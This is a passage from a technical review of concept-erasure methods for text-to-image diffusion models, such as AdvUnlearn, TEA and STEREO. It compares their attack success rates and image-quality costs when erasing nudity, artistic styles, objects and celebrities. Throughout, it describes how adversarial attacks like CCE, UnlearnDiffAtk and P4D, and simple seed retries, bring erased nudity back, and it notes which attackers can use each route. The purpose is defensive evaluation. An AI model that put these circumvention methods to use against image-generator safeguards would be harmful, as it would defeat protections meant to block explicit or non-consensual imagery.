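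These tests used ordinary prompts. An edit to one layer can stop "Van Gogh" from producing the style while other prompts still produce it.

### Nudity needs more than the first layer

Zhang and colleagues checked this by running AdvUnlearn on only the first few layers of the encoder and varying the number. For styles and objects, training the first layer alone gave satisfactory robustness and image quality. That fits the tracing result, and it is a striking one, since each of the 12 layers has only about 7 million parameters. (The table of token embeddings accounts for another 38 million.)

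For nudity, training only the first layers wasn't enough. Robustness kept improving as they trained more layers, at a slight cost in CLIP score.

Basu and colleagues didn't trace nudity, which may behave differently from the concepts they traced. The causal layer they found acts at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh". One attack in the AdvUnlearn paper starts from the prompt "woman standing in the doorway", which has no such token for nudity. To block this attack, an encoder probably has to combine information from several words, which later layers are better placed to do.

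The number of trainable weights could also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues always added layers from the front, so every run that trained more layers also trained more weights. Training only the last six layers would help distinguish the two explanations, but they don't report such a run.

The tracing result is a good argument for training the encoder to remove a style or an object, but a poor one for training it to remove nudity, the concept studied in most of the experiments.

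### The single layer disappears in larger models

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on more models. They found the single causal layer in the encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 language model. They concluded that a single causal layer arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself.

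Causal layers were dense in the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, made up only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net, and were absent from DeepFloyd's.

The 2024 paper also weakens the claim that concepts are hard to target in a U-Net. Basu and colleagues included an artist's name in the prompt for most cross-attention layers but left it out for a few adjacent ones. If the style vanished, they concluded that those layers controlled it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers controlled style and another two controlled objects. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. Editing those layers removed the style or object in most of the models.

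The two papers' results are compatible because their tests differ. The 2023 paper tests whether a layer can restore a style when the text input is corrupted everywhere else, while the 2024 paper tests whether layers can remove a style when the input is intact everywhere else. A layer could easily fail the 2023 test, which is harder, and pass the 2024 one. The 2024 result is more useful for deciding where to edit, and it shows that small edits can work in the U-Net as well. Both papers measured success on ordinary prompts.

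Yin and colleagues trained only the smaller of SD-XL's two text encoders, then generated images for the I2P prompts without an attack. The share of images with nudity fell from 11.33% to 5.42%, while ESD reduced it only to 10.27%. So training an encoder can help even in a model without a single causal layer. But nudity still appeared about half as often as before, perhaps because the second encoder still passed on the original information. In a model with two encoders, the argument that every prompt goes through the encoder applies only if the developer trains both. Yin and colleagues leave open whether training both would improve the result.

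### Five cells out of eight

The most direct evidence for training the encoder comes from comparing the same methods on both networks. In the nudity experiments in the AdvUnlearn paper, Zhang and colleagues varied which network they trained, whether they searched for an attack at each step, and whether they used a retain set to protect ordinary images. They report five of the eight possible combinations. Each cell gives the ASR, then the FID.

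| Attack search | Retain set | U-Net | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 73.24% / 18.18 (ESD) | 3.52% / 59.10 (ESD) |
| Yes | No | 43.48% / 26.48 (AT-ESD) | not reported |
| No | Yes | not reported | not reported |
| Yes | Yes | 64.79% / 19.88 (AdvUnlearn) | 21.13% / 19.34 (AdvUnlearn) |

The bottom row gives the best evidence for training the encoder. With the full method, training the encoder instead of the U-Net cut successful attacks from 92 to 30 out of 142 and slightly improved the FID. The drop of 62 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

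Tuning might explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues chose the retain term's weight by a search, and they describe their learning rate as the one for fine-tuning the text encoder. They don't mention a separate search for the U-Net. Settings that suit a network of 123 million parameters may not suit one seven times as large, so a well-tuned U-Net version might do better than 64.79%.

In the top row, plain ESD on the encoder, with no attack search, allowed only five successful attacks. It is much more robust than AdvUnlearn by this measure, but its FID of 59.10 means it badly damaged ordinary images, so the low ASR is of little use.

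Because ESD's loss doesn't protect other prompts, training the encoder to move $T(\text{nudity})$ out of $H$ can also corrupt its output for those prompts. Training the U-Net with the same loss did far less damage. One likely reason is that the U-Net learned to use only the matrices that the original encoder produces, and a shift in the encoder's output reaches every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.

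Yin and colleagues saw the same collapse with S-GRACE. When they removed the term that protects other prompts, the ASR fell to zero, but the FID rose from 15.01 to 87.27 and the CLIP score fell from 29.44 to 16.70. They call this kind of robustness trivial.

When applied to the text encoder, AdvUnlearn adds both a retain set and an attack search to plain ESD. Image quality recovers, and the ASR rises from 3.52% to 21.13%. The retain set is surely responsible for the better images, but how much the attack search contributes is unknown, because the table has no encoder trained with the retain set and without the search. If such an encoder also had an ASR of about 20%, the 30,000 attack steps would have achieved nothing, whereas an ASR of 60% or 70% would mean that the search was responsible for nearly all of AdvUnlearn's robustness.

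### Evidence on the missing control

One result in the AdvUnlearn paper suggests that the search for adversarial prompts during training may matter less than one would expect from the compute it uses. When Zhang and colleagues cut the search from 30 steps to one, the attack success rate (ASR) rose only to 28.87%, or 41 successful attacks instead of 30. One gradient step from a random starting point is a weak attack, but training against it still made the text encoder far more robust than the U-Net trained with 30 steps.

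An experiment with S-GRACE points the other way. S-GRACE alternates between searching for adversarial embeddings and training the encoder against them. Its training loss is

$$\big[1+\text{sim}(T(c_e),T_{\theta}(c^*))\big]+\alpha\big[1-\text{sim}(T(c^*),T_{\theta}(c^*))\big]+\beta\left\|T(\tilde{c})-T_{\theta}(\tilde{c})\right\|_2^2$$

averaged over eight adversarial embeddings $c^*$ and 16 ordinary prompts $\tilde{c}$. $T$ is the original encoder, $T_\theta$ the one in training, and sim the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The first term moves the output for an adversarial embedding away from the original output for "nudity". The second stops it from moving too far from its own original output, so that it ends up at something related to the concept. The third keeps the outputs for ordinary prompts where they were, much as AdvUnlearn's retain set does for noise predictions.

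The search looks for an embedding that helps the model denoise an image of the concept. To save time, it uses a single noise sample for all ten steps. Yin and colleagues also add a term that keeps the embedding close in meaning to "nudity", which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 73.94% to 12.68%.

When an encoder was trained with protection for ordinary prompts but a poor search for adversarial prompts, 105 of 142 attacks succeeded. This suggests that training the encoder isn't enough and the quality of the search matters a great deal.

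This run isn't quite the missing control, though, because it still used a search and its loss differs from AdvUnlearn's. The model trained with the poor search also had nearly the same CLIP score as unmodified Stable Diffusion (31.23 against 31.34), so the training may have changed very little. A larger erasure weight might have lowered the attack success rate without any change to the search. The clean test would train AdvUnlearn's encoder version on the plain prompt "nudity" at every step, with everything else unchanged. Two later methods, DES and TEA, train encoders without an attack search, but both also differ from AdvUnlearn in other ways.

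Yin and colleagues also suggest that AdvUnlearn's own search is far from ideal, because it draws only one new noise sample at each step and so estimates the loss roughly. They compared this with a search that used ten samples per step, on an ESD model only partly trained to erase nudity. After ten steps, embeddings from the one-sample search produced images with a CLIP score of 23.35 for nudity, against 26.16 for the ten-sample search, which means they brought back less of the concept. AdvUnlearn takes 30 steps, so the gap may be smaller there.

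### Adversarial training of the U-Net

Other researchers kept the encoder fixed and got better results from the U-Net than AdvUnlearn did. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, trained the U-Net against perturbations of the encoder's output. In the notation above, their loss is

$$\left\|U_{\theta}\big(x_t,\,T(c_e)+\delta\big)-\text{target}\right\|_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_{\infty}\leq\rho$$

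where the target is the one from ESD and $\delta$ is the perturbation that does most to bring the concept back, with no entry larger than $\rho$. This defends a neighbourhood of $T(\text{nudity})$ directly, including matrices that no prompt could produce. It therefore covers an attacker who bypasses the encoder, at least within that neighbourhood, which AdvUnlearn's encoder can't do.

Kim and colleagues attack at a single denoising time step to reduce the computation needed for the search. They first checked that one step was enough by attacking an ESD model with 142 nudity prompts, and the perturbation brought nudity back. They report that their training then lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for nudity by 30 percentage points against the leading attack that uses the model's weights.

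The frozen model in AdvUnlearn should probably receive plain "nudity" rather than the attacked prompt. Kim and colleagues tried both versions of the loss on the U-Net, and keeping the plain phrase in the target gave a lower rate of nudity on I2P prompts (0.05 against 0.08) and a better FID (25.16 against 33.12).

AEGIS, the method with an optimised erasure target, also trains the denoiser. Instead of using a retain set, Li and colleagues penalise the distance between the new weights and the original ones, and remove the part of that penalty's gradient that works against the erasure. They report attack success rates about 5 percentage points lower than those of earlier methods for nudity and 24 points lower for Van Gogh's style.

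Their target also lowered AdvUnlearn's ASR to 5.63%, apparently in the U-Net version. If so, the original target may have limited AdvUnlearn more than the choice of network did. But without a measure of image quality, this low ASR could be as misleading as that of plain ESD on the encoder.

STEREO, a method from 2025, trains the denoiser as well. According to the survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), STEREO first searches for a range of adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then erases the concept once by aligning those prompts with harmless anchor concepts. AdvUnlearn instead repeats a short search before every update.

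Yin and colleagues compared most of these methods on nudity, copying some of the rates from earlier papers and measuring others themselves. Besides UnlearnDiffAtk, they used CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure), which searches more freely because it learns a new token embedding from images of the concept and can use vectors that don't match any word. Receler and CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser) both work on the U-Net. Their CLIP scores are on a scale 100 times larger than AdvUnlearn's, and their FIDs come from a different set of captions. On those captions, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.05 and a CLIP score of 31.34.

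| Method | Trained network | UnlearnDiffAtk ASR | CCE ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 57.75% | 15.04 | 29.30 |
| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 12.68% | 59.86% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
| RACE | U-Net | 47.00% | 71.13% | 16.05 | 29.42 |
| STEREO | U-Net | 30.99% | 5.63% | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| Receler | U-Net | 42.25% | not reported | 14.10 | 31.02 |
| CPE | U-Net | 30.28% | not reported | 13.89 | 31.19 |

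The standard attack succeeds least often against the two encoder methods, S-GRACE and AdvUnlearn. S-GRACE beats AdvUnlearn by 12 prompts out of 142, which is too small a difference to be sure which is more robust. AdvUnlearn beats CPE by a similar margin of 13 prompts, but CPE has almost the same CLIP score as the original model, so a developer who cares about ordinary images could reasonably choose CPE.

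CCE changes the ranking. It succeeds against both encoder methods more than half the time, and against RACE even more often, but it rarely succeeds against STEREO. The choice of network to train doesn't explain this difference, since RACE and STEREO both train the U-Net. Yin and colleagues attribute STEREO's resistance to its search, which uses the same kind of embeddings that CCE finds. A method that trains the encoder with the same search might resist CCE just as well.

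In a separate comparison, *BARRIER* (2026) reports a similar result for CCE, with rates of 66.31% for AdvUnlearn and 4.21% for STEREO. Its rates for UnlearnDiffAtk are much lower and nearly equal, at 3.40% for AdvUnlearn and 4.21% for STEREO. The prompts in that test were easier to defend against. Without any attack, they made the original model produce nudity 74.73% of the time, compared with 92.25% in the test by Yin and colleagues.

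STEREO's robustness may come with damage that these averages miss. Its FID and CLIP score for nudity are close to AdvUnlearn's or better in both comparisons. But *SuMa* (2025), which tested narrower concepts such as individual objects and celebrities, found that STEREO's defence against CCE lowered image quality. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also found that STEREO significantly damaged concepts meant to be kept. Everyday captions seldom mention concepts closely related to the erased one, so a model can lose many of these concepts with little effect on its FID.

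## How well the trained encoder resists attack, and what ordinary images lose

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained separate AdvUnlearn encoders for nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, then attacked each with UnlearnDiffAtk. The table compares AdvUnlearn with the rival that had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in the paper, excluding rivals with an FID above 50. SalUn retrains only the U-Net weights that matter most for the concept, and EraseDiff is another erasure method from 2024.

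| Concept | AdvUnlearn ASR | FID | CLIP score | Best rival | Rival ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 | SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| Van Gogh | 2% | 16.96 | 0.308 | ESD | 36% | 18.71 | 0.304 |
| Church | 6% | 18.06 | 0.305 | EraseDiff | 52% | 17.46 | 0.310 |
| Parachute | 14% | 17.78 | 0.306 | ESD | 58% | 21.40 | 0.299 |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 17.26 | 0.307 | SalUn | 14% | 17.97 | 0.313 |
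| Garbage truck | 8% | 17.92 | 0.305 | ESD | 26% | 24.81 | 0.290 |

For Van Gogh, churches and parachutes, AdvUnlearn's lead is far too large to be chance. For tench, two of the 50 attacks succeeded against AdvUnlearn and seven against SalUn, a difference that could easily be chance, and SalUn's images matched their prompts slightly better.

The FID limit excludes ScissorHands, which had an ASR of 6% for churches and 2% for garbage trucks but an FID of about 68 for both. It also excludes EraseDiff's nudity model, which had an ASR of 2.11% but an FID of 233.31. That model and ScissorHands' nudity model each produced much the same image regardless of the prompt.

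AdvUnlearn did worst on nudity. This may be partly because the attack could add five tokens for nudity but only three for the other concepts, and because many of the nudity prompts never mention nudity. AdvUnlearn's training search may also find weaker attacks for nudity. Yin and colleagues compared a low-compute search like AdvUnlearn's with a more thorough one. The low-compute search did almost as well for Van Gogh (CLIP scores of 27.24 against 27.27), slightly worse for churches (24.32 against 25.23) and much worse for nudity. AdvUnlearn's ASR rises in the same order, from 2% for Van Gogh to 6% for churches and 21% for nudity. Three concepts are too few to establish a link, but this pattern is what one would expect if a weak search in training makes the defence less robust.

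### SalUn's lower rate for nudity

Sixteen attacks on nudity succeeded against SalUn, compared with 30 against AdvUnlearn, but much of SalUn's apparent robustness comes from damage to the model. *Sculpting Memory* (2025) reports that SalUn often generates meaningless images of people, even for prompts that aren't especially sensitive. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) excludes SalUn from its robustness comparison because it attributes the low attack success rate against SalUn to model collapse.

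AdvUnlearn's pictures look much more realistic than SalUn's but match their prompts only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn as significantly better on both FID, which measures realism, and CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts. The FID results support this, but the CLIP scores are almost the same, at 0.290 for AdvUnlearn and 0.287 for SalUn, while ESD scored 0.302. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival way to train the text encoder, reports the same pattern on a scale 100 times larger, with 29.17 for AdvUnlearn, 28.80 for SalUn and 30.55 for ESD.

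### What the attacker may change

UnlearnDiffAtk can add only real tokens to a prompt. PEZ and PH2P are also limited to real tokens, but they generate a whole prompt to match a target image. Their success rates were lower than UnlearnDiffAtk's, at most 5.63% for nudity and 6% for the other concepts.

Zhang and colleagues measured much higher success rates for CCE, which can use a vector that matches no real token:

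| Concept | Best attack limited to real tokens | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

Five tokens allow about $3\times10^{23}$ combinations, which is a large but finite set of points. A free vector can also lie between them, where the encoder may behave differently. Under CCE, the result for nudity is no longer very different from those for other concepts. The 2% for Van Gogh is weak evidence that the model has lost the ability to paint in his style, since the U-Net still has that ability because AdvUnlearn never changed it.

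AdvUnlearn's training search also uses a free vector, but the search is short and always places the vector before the word "nudity", which may explain its weakness here. An encoder could learn to neutralise "nudity" after almost any prefix without learning to neutralise a different vector with the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues also trained one encoder with the vector in place of the word, but they report only its ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk, which was worse. Measuring its ASR under CCE would test this explanation.

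The later comparisons by Yin and colleagues and in *BARRIER* put CCE's rate for nudity higher still.

How much this matters depends on who can insert a vector. Someone typing into a website can't, and someone with the model's files can but would find it easier to restore the original encoder. In practice, CCE therefore mainly threatens services that keep their weights private but let users upload their own embeddings. UnlearnDiffAtk needs the weights to find a prompt, but anyone can then type that prompt into another copy of the same model.

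### Fixed prompts and attacks fitted to the model

AdvUnlearn looks far more robust in the 2026 tests by Farashah and colleagues, who ran its nudity encoder on three sets of adversarial prompts made with the attack tools MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. The attacks succeeded 2.10%, 0.93% and 1.10% of the time, respectively, for an average of 1.38%. The average against unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 92.58%. The Ring-A-Bell and P4D rates against AdvUnlearn are consistent with one success in 107 prompts and three in 272.

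P4D also appears in the 2024 paper, where its success rate against AdvUnlearn was 19.72%. The two papers used it differently. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on each model they tested, so it could look for prompts that worked on that model. Farashah and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts, to represent an attacker with no access to the model. Both papers tested several of the same methods:

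| Method | P4D run on the tested model (2024) | Fixed P4D prompts (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 91.55% | 71.32% |
| UCE | 75.35% | 33.09% |
| ESD | 71.27% | 26.10% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.72% | 1.10% |
| SalUn | 12.68% | 5.15% |

Every method does better against fixed prompts. The gap isn't entirely due to the attack, because the original prompts also differed and the nudity detector's settings may have too. But the attack success rate for AdvUnlearn fell by a factor of 18, compared with less than three for ESD and SalUn. Adversarial prompts that work on other models seem to transfer poorly to AdvUnlearn's encoder, though prompts fitted to it still work about one time in five.

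The 1.38% rate is a reasonable guide to what happens when people paste in adversarial prompts they found online. The 19.72% and 21.13% rates apply to an attacker who has the weights and takes the time to optimise prompts against them. A claim that AdvUnlearn is robust to attack should be based on the higher rates, because a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to a new defence.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that P4D did slightly worse than UnlearnDiffAtk because AdvUnlearn trains against the same loss that P4D uses. However, P4D had 28 successes and UnlearnDiffAtk had 30, so the difference may be due to chance.

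Farashah and colleagues also ran attacks with full access to the model, this time on encoders trained to erase ten celebrities. UnlearnDiffAtk brought back the erased person in 6% of 50 images for AdvUnlearn and 92% for ESD. This is independent evidence that AdvUnlearn resists attack better than ESD even when the attack is fitted to the model.

*UnHype* (2026) reports figures for AdvUnlearn, including 0% under Ring-A-Bell and 1.05% without an attack, that are identical to those in *BARRIER*, so the two papers probably share one set of measurements and are not independent evidence. *UnHype* describes the test as 95 prompts derived from I2P.

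The same prompt can also give a safe image from one starting noise and a nude one from another. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, generated images for 200 nudity prompts without any attack, first with one fixed seed (the number that sets the noise) and then with 20 others. For ESD, the share of nude images hardly changed, from 14.0% with the fixed seed to 12.75% with the others. But among the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, 7% of the new images showed nudity. A test with one seed can therefore estimate the average rate well and still miss prompts that are unsafe with other seeds. Their main comparison doesn't include AdvUnlearn, so it is unclear how often an attacker could succeed against it just by trying more seeds.

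### Image quality on everyday captions

Four papers measured AdvUnlearn's nudity encoder on captions from COCO. The table puts all the CLIP scores on the larger scale.

| Paper | Original FID | AdvUnlearn FID | Original CLIP score | AdvUnlearn CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16.70 | 19.34 | 31.1 | 29.0 |
| Yin and colleagues | 14.05 | 15.04 | 31.34 | 29.30 |
| *BARRIER* | 14.13 | 15.84 | 31.33 | 29.27 |
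| Farashah and colleagues | not reported | 14.37 | 31.45 | 29.17 |

The 14.37 in the last row appears to measure how far AdvUnlearn's images have moved from the original model's, so it is not evidence of an improvement on that model. Zhang and colleagues compared generated images with real photographs, and the original model's FIDs in the next two rows suggest the same kind of comparison. Farashah and colleagues left the original model's FID blank, apparently because they used its own images as the reference. An FID of zero would then mean that the erasure had changed nothing. SPM, one of the methods they tested, scored 5.52, which is far closer to the reference than the original model comes to real photographs in any of the other papers.

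FID also depends on the number of images, so only FIDs from the same table are safe to compare. Farashah and colleagues' encoder scored 13.96 on 5,000 images and 46.50 on 1,000.

The CLIP scores are easier to compare. Every paper shows a fall of 2.0 to 2.3 points when nudity is erased. Zhang and colleagues measured falls of only 0.3 to 0.6 points for Van Gogh and the four objects, so erasing nudity lowers the score several times as much as erasing a style or an object.

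Some of that extra damage to ordinary images comes from the lower weight on the retain set for nudity. But even at a weight of 0.7, the nudity encoder's CLIP score stayed below 30.5, the lowest score among the other five. The rest may arise because many everyday captions mention people, and a model that unlearns nudity is likely to draw people less well.

### Missing people, stars and faces

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, looked for this kind of damage directly. They reasoned that erasure may also remove harmless things that often appear alongside the erased concept, so they checked for people when nudity was erased, stars when Van Gogh was erased, and fresh water when tench was erased. In their examples, the AdvUnlearn model trained to erase nudity failed to draw a person even for the prompt "A person".

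To measure how often erasure removes harmless things across many images, the researchers generate pictures from prompts that mention a harmless thing. CLIP then compares each picture with the word for that thing, such as "person", and with 80 unrelated object names. The score is the share of pictures for which the right word matches best. The score had a correlation of 0.905 with human counts of the same things, and the human counts showed that existing erasure methods often removed them.

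The retain set may explain why AdvUnlearn loses people, since its filter could plausibly have removed "a photo of a person".

A test by Komaei Koma and colleagues suggests that everyday captions understate this kind of damage. They measured CLIP scores on prompts with the explicit words removed, such as "a person" instead of "a nude person". ESD scored 10% below the original model on these prompts, but only 3% below it on the COCO captions in the 2024 paper. SalUn scored 19% below the original model on the first set and 8% below it on the second. If AdvUnlearn follows the same pattern, its loss on harmless prompts about people would be considerably larger than its loss of about 7% on everyday captions.

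The sample images for objects are more encouraging. With AdvUnlearn's encoder, the prompt "garbage truck in a parking lot" produced an empty parking lot, so the object was removed and the scene kept. "Baby tench in a pond" produced a human baby in a pond, which is a fairly literal match for the prompt without the fish.

Erasing one artist can also change how the model draws others. Farashah and colleagues compared images from the original and erased models using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where zero means identical. After AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh, the distance was 0.40 for prompts naming him and 0.22 for prompts naming other artists. After it erased Kelly McKernan, whose style is less famous, the distances were 0.37 and 0.28. These results show that the encoder affected other artists' styles far more than an FID of 16.96 and a CLIP score of 0.308 would suggest, but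 they don't prove that those styles got worse, because LPIPS also counts harmless visible changes.

Losses were clearer in the celebrity tests. Farashah and colleagues erased one, five or ten celebrities, then prompted each model for images of 100 others. A face recogniser identified the right person in 89.8% of the original model's images. AdvUnlearn had a lower recognition rate than the rival encoder in all three tests, which puts it below 82.6% after ten erasures.

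After AdvUnlearn erased a celebrity, prompts naming that person also often produced images with no face at all. When Melania Trump was the only person erased, the detector found a face in 70.8% of the 250 images generated from prompts naming her. In a test that erased five other celebrities, the share was 82.8%. The two tests used different people, so the higher share doesn't mean that erasing more people does less damage.

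ESD had the same problem, with faces in 66.0% to 73.6% of its images, while UCE stayed above 98%. The training target is a likely reason. ESD and AdvUnlearn both push the model's prediction away from the named person, which can easily push it away from faces in general. UCE instead maps the name to a chosen replacement, which gives the model something definite to draw.

Missing faces also make the attack results harder to interpret. The recogniser can't identify anyone in an image without a face, so the image counts as a successful erasure. Some of AdvUnlearn's robustness in the ten-celebrity test, where only 6% of attacks succeeded, may therefore come from images without faces.

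## Other ways to train a robust text encoder

Two later methods, DES (2025) and TEA (2026), train the text encoder without the attack search that AdvUnlearn runs before every update. In the tests so far, they resist attack about as well as AdvUnlearn and do less damage to ordinary images.

The methods aim for different kinds of robustness. AdvUnlearn trains the encoder to withstand the worst prompt that a search can find. TEA trains it to make its outputs for unsafe prompts indistinguishable from its outputs for safe ones, which would leave the denoiser no signal of unsafe content. DES also moves the outputs for unsafe prompts into the safe region, but uses a fixed target for each prompt. Research on CLIP itself aims to keep the encoded meaning of a prompt stable when someone changes a letter or two. A diffusion model whose encoder had only this last kind of robustness would produce nudity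 for a misspelled request as readily as for a correctly spelled one.

### TEA: fooling a discriminator

Farashah and colleagues train TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) on pairs of prompts. For nudity, they had the language model GPT-5.3 Instant write 50 explicit prompts and five safe "anchor prompts" for each, making 250 pairs. One pair matches "topless woman in garden" with "woman in floral summer dress in garden", which keeps the subject and setting but leaves out the nudity.

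A second, much smaller network, the discriminator, receives the encoder's output vector for a single token and estimates the probability $D$ that the token came from an unsafe prompt. The encoder learns to fool it. For one pair of prompts, the encoder's loss is

$$\ell_{\text{TEA}}=0.5\ \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\Big[-\log\big(1-D(h^{c}_t)\big)\Big]+\underset{t}{\text{mean}}\Big[1-\text{sim}\big(h^{a}_t,\,h^{a,o}_t\big)\Big]$$

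Here $h^c_t$ and $h^a_t$ are the current encoder's outputs at token $t$ of the unsafe prompt and of the anchor, and $h^{a,o}_t$ is the original encoder's output at token $t$ of the anchor. Both averages exclude padding.

The first term is large when the discriminator correctly classifies the unsafe prompt. A token contributes 2.3 before weighting if $D$ is 0.9, and 0.69 if $D$ is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The second term, the preservation loss, keeps the outputs for safe prompts close to the originals. Without it, the encoder could make safe and unsafe prompts indistinguishable by moving the safe ones towards the unsafe ones, or by giving every prompt the same output.

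Each round of training first updates the discriminator to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, then updates the encoder to make them harder to distinguish. Both kinds of prompt pass through the current encoder at every step. When Farashah and colleagues instead took the anchor vectors from the frozen original encoder, the discriminator soon became so good at telling the prompts apart that its gradients were of little use for training the encoder.

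Machine-learning researchers also call this contest adversarial, but it involves no adversarial prompts, and the 300 training prompts stay the same throughout. With 32 pairs per batch and two passes over the data, the encoder gets about 16 updates, compared with 1,000 in AdvUnlearn at the same learning rate.

### A bound on the average prompt

Farashah and colleagues justify this design with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and must work on another. Let $r(z)$ be the probability that the frozen denoiser draws nudity when it receives the encoder output $z$. The risk for unsafe prompts, $R_c$, is the average of $r$ over a distribution of such prompts, and $R_a$ is the same average for anchor prompts. Then

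$$R_c\ \leq\ R_a+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{F}}$$

where

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}=2\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\Big|\Pr_{c}\big[f(T_\theta(c))=1\big]-\Pr_{a}\big[f(T_\theta(a))=1\big]\Big|$$

$d_{\mathcal{F}}$ measures how well the best classifier $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$ can tell the encoder's outputs for unsafe prompts $c$ from its outputs for safe anchor prompts $a$. The rate at which unsafe prompts produce nudity is at most the rate for safe prompts plus half of $d_{\mathcal{F}}$. For example, if the best classifier flags 12% of unsafe prompts and 2% of safe ones, half of $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is 0.10. If safe prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, unsafe prompts then do so at most 11% of the time.

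The proof uses a classifier that flags an output $z$ when $r(z)>t$, for any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. By the definition of $d_{\mathcal{F}}$, the shares of unsafe and safe prompts that it flags differ by at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{F}}$. Because $r$ lies between 0 and 1, its average equals the integral of $\Pr[r(z)>t]$ over $t$ from 0 to 1. Integrating the difference in shares over $t$ therefore shows that the two risks also differ by at most $\frac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{F}}$.

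The bound covers the average risk over unsafe prompts, but an attacker looks for the worst prompt. A risk of 1% could mean that every unsafe prompt produces nudity once in a hundred images, or that one prompt in a hundred produces it every time. In the second case, an attacker would only need to find one such prompt. Adversarial strings such as "leonardnon pedro" also have almost no probability under any realistic distribution of prompts, so they could all succeed without noticeably raising the average.

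The proof also requires $\mathcal{F}$ to contain every classifier that thresholds $r$, and $r$ depends on the entire denoiser. TEA's discriminator has two layers and processes one token at a time. The encoder could fool it completely while a more powerful classifier, or the denoiser, could still distinguish the prompts. An encoder that made every prompt produce a grey square would also satisfy the bound perfectly, so image quality depends on the preservation loss.

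Farashah and colleagues also prove that, with an ideal discriminator and a flexible enough encoder, the adversarial game has an equilibrium where the two output distributions are identical. There, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input, which provides no gradient for updating the encoder. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this equilibrium.

To measure how far training gets, they averaged the token vectors of each prompt at each layer of the encoder and trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe prompts from anchors. TEA made the two harder to separate at every transformer layer, most of all at the last ones. Unsafe prompts remained almost perfectly separable from unrelated COCO captions, which is evidence that the encoder hadn't simply collapsed.

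### Scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4

TEA reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on three fixed sets of adversarial prompts from 92.58% to 1.14%, about the same as AdvUnlearn's 1.38%. These rates are consistent with 18 successes for TEA and 25 for AdvUnlearn out of 1,379 prompts, a difference too small to rank the two methods.

TEA and AdvUnlearn differ more clearly in image quality. The original model's CLIP score was 31.45. TEA lowered it to 30.72 and AdvUnlearn to 29.17, so TEA lost about a third as much. Their FIDs, which here apparently measure the distance from the original model's images, were almost the same (13.96 for TEA and 14.37 for AdvUnlearn). So TEA seems to change ordinary pictures nearly as much as AdvUnlearn, but its pictures match their prompts better.

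TEA also did well when the attacker could fit prompts to the model, which is a harder test than fixed prompts. It had the lowest ASR of the compared methods under UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA and Ring-A-Bell. In the test with ten erased celebrities, UnlearnDiffAtk brought back the person in two of 50 images for TEA and three of 50 for AdvUnlearn.

Missing faces explain little of TEA's result, unlike AdvUnlearn's. At least 96.8% of TEA's images for erased celebrities contained a face, probably because the discriminator accepts an output only if it resembles an output for an anchor prompt.

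TEA also affected other artists less than AdvUnlearn did. After erasing Van Gogh, both methods produced images with an LPIPS distance of 0.40 from the originals for prompts naming him. For prompts naming other artists, the distance was 0.18 with TEA and 0.22 with AdvUnlearn.

On the I2P prompts, which are unoptimised and written by real users, TEA cut NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts by more than 99% compared with the original model, leaving eight. Most of the training prompts describe women, but detections of male nudity fell by a similar proportion.

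### Nudity spreads to other words

An unsafe prompt and its anchor may differ in only one or two words. To test whether training on those words is enough, Farashah and colleagues marked the words that convey nudity in every training prompt and applied the discriminator's loss only to them.

| Tokens aligned | MMA ASR | Ring-A-Bell ASR | P4D ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept words only | 28.30% | 0.00% | 6.99% | 30.88 |
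| All tokens except padding | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 30.65 |

Training on the concept words alone preserved ordinary images slightly better, but successful MMA attacks rose from 12 to 283 out of 1,000.

This happens because attention spreads the concept to later tokens. In "a nude woman in a forest", the encoder's outputs for "woman" and "forest" also contain information about "nude". If training changes only the output for "nude", the denoiser can still recover the concept from the outputs after it. Newer image generators use the language model T5 as an additional encoder. In T5, information flows in both directions, so the outputs for words before "nude" carry the concept as well.

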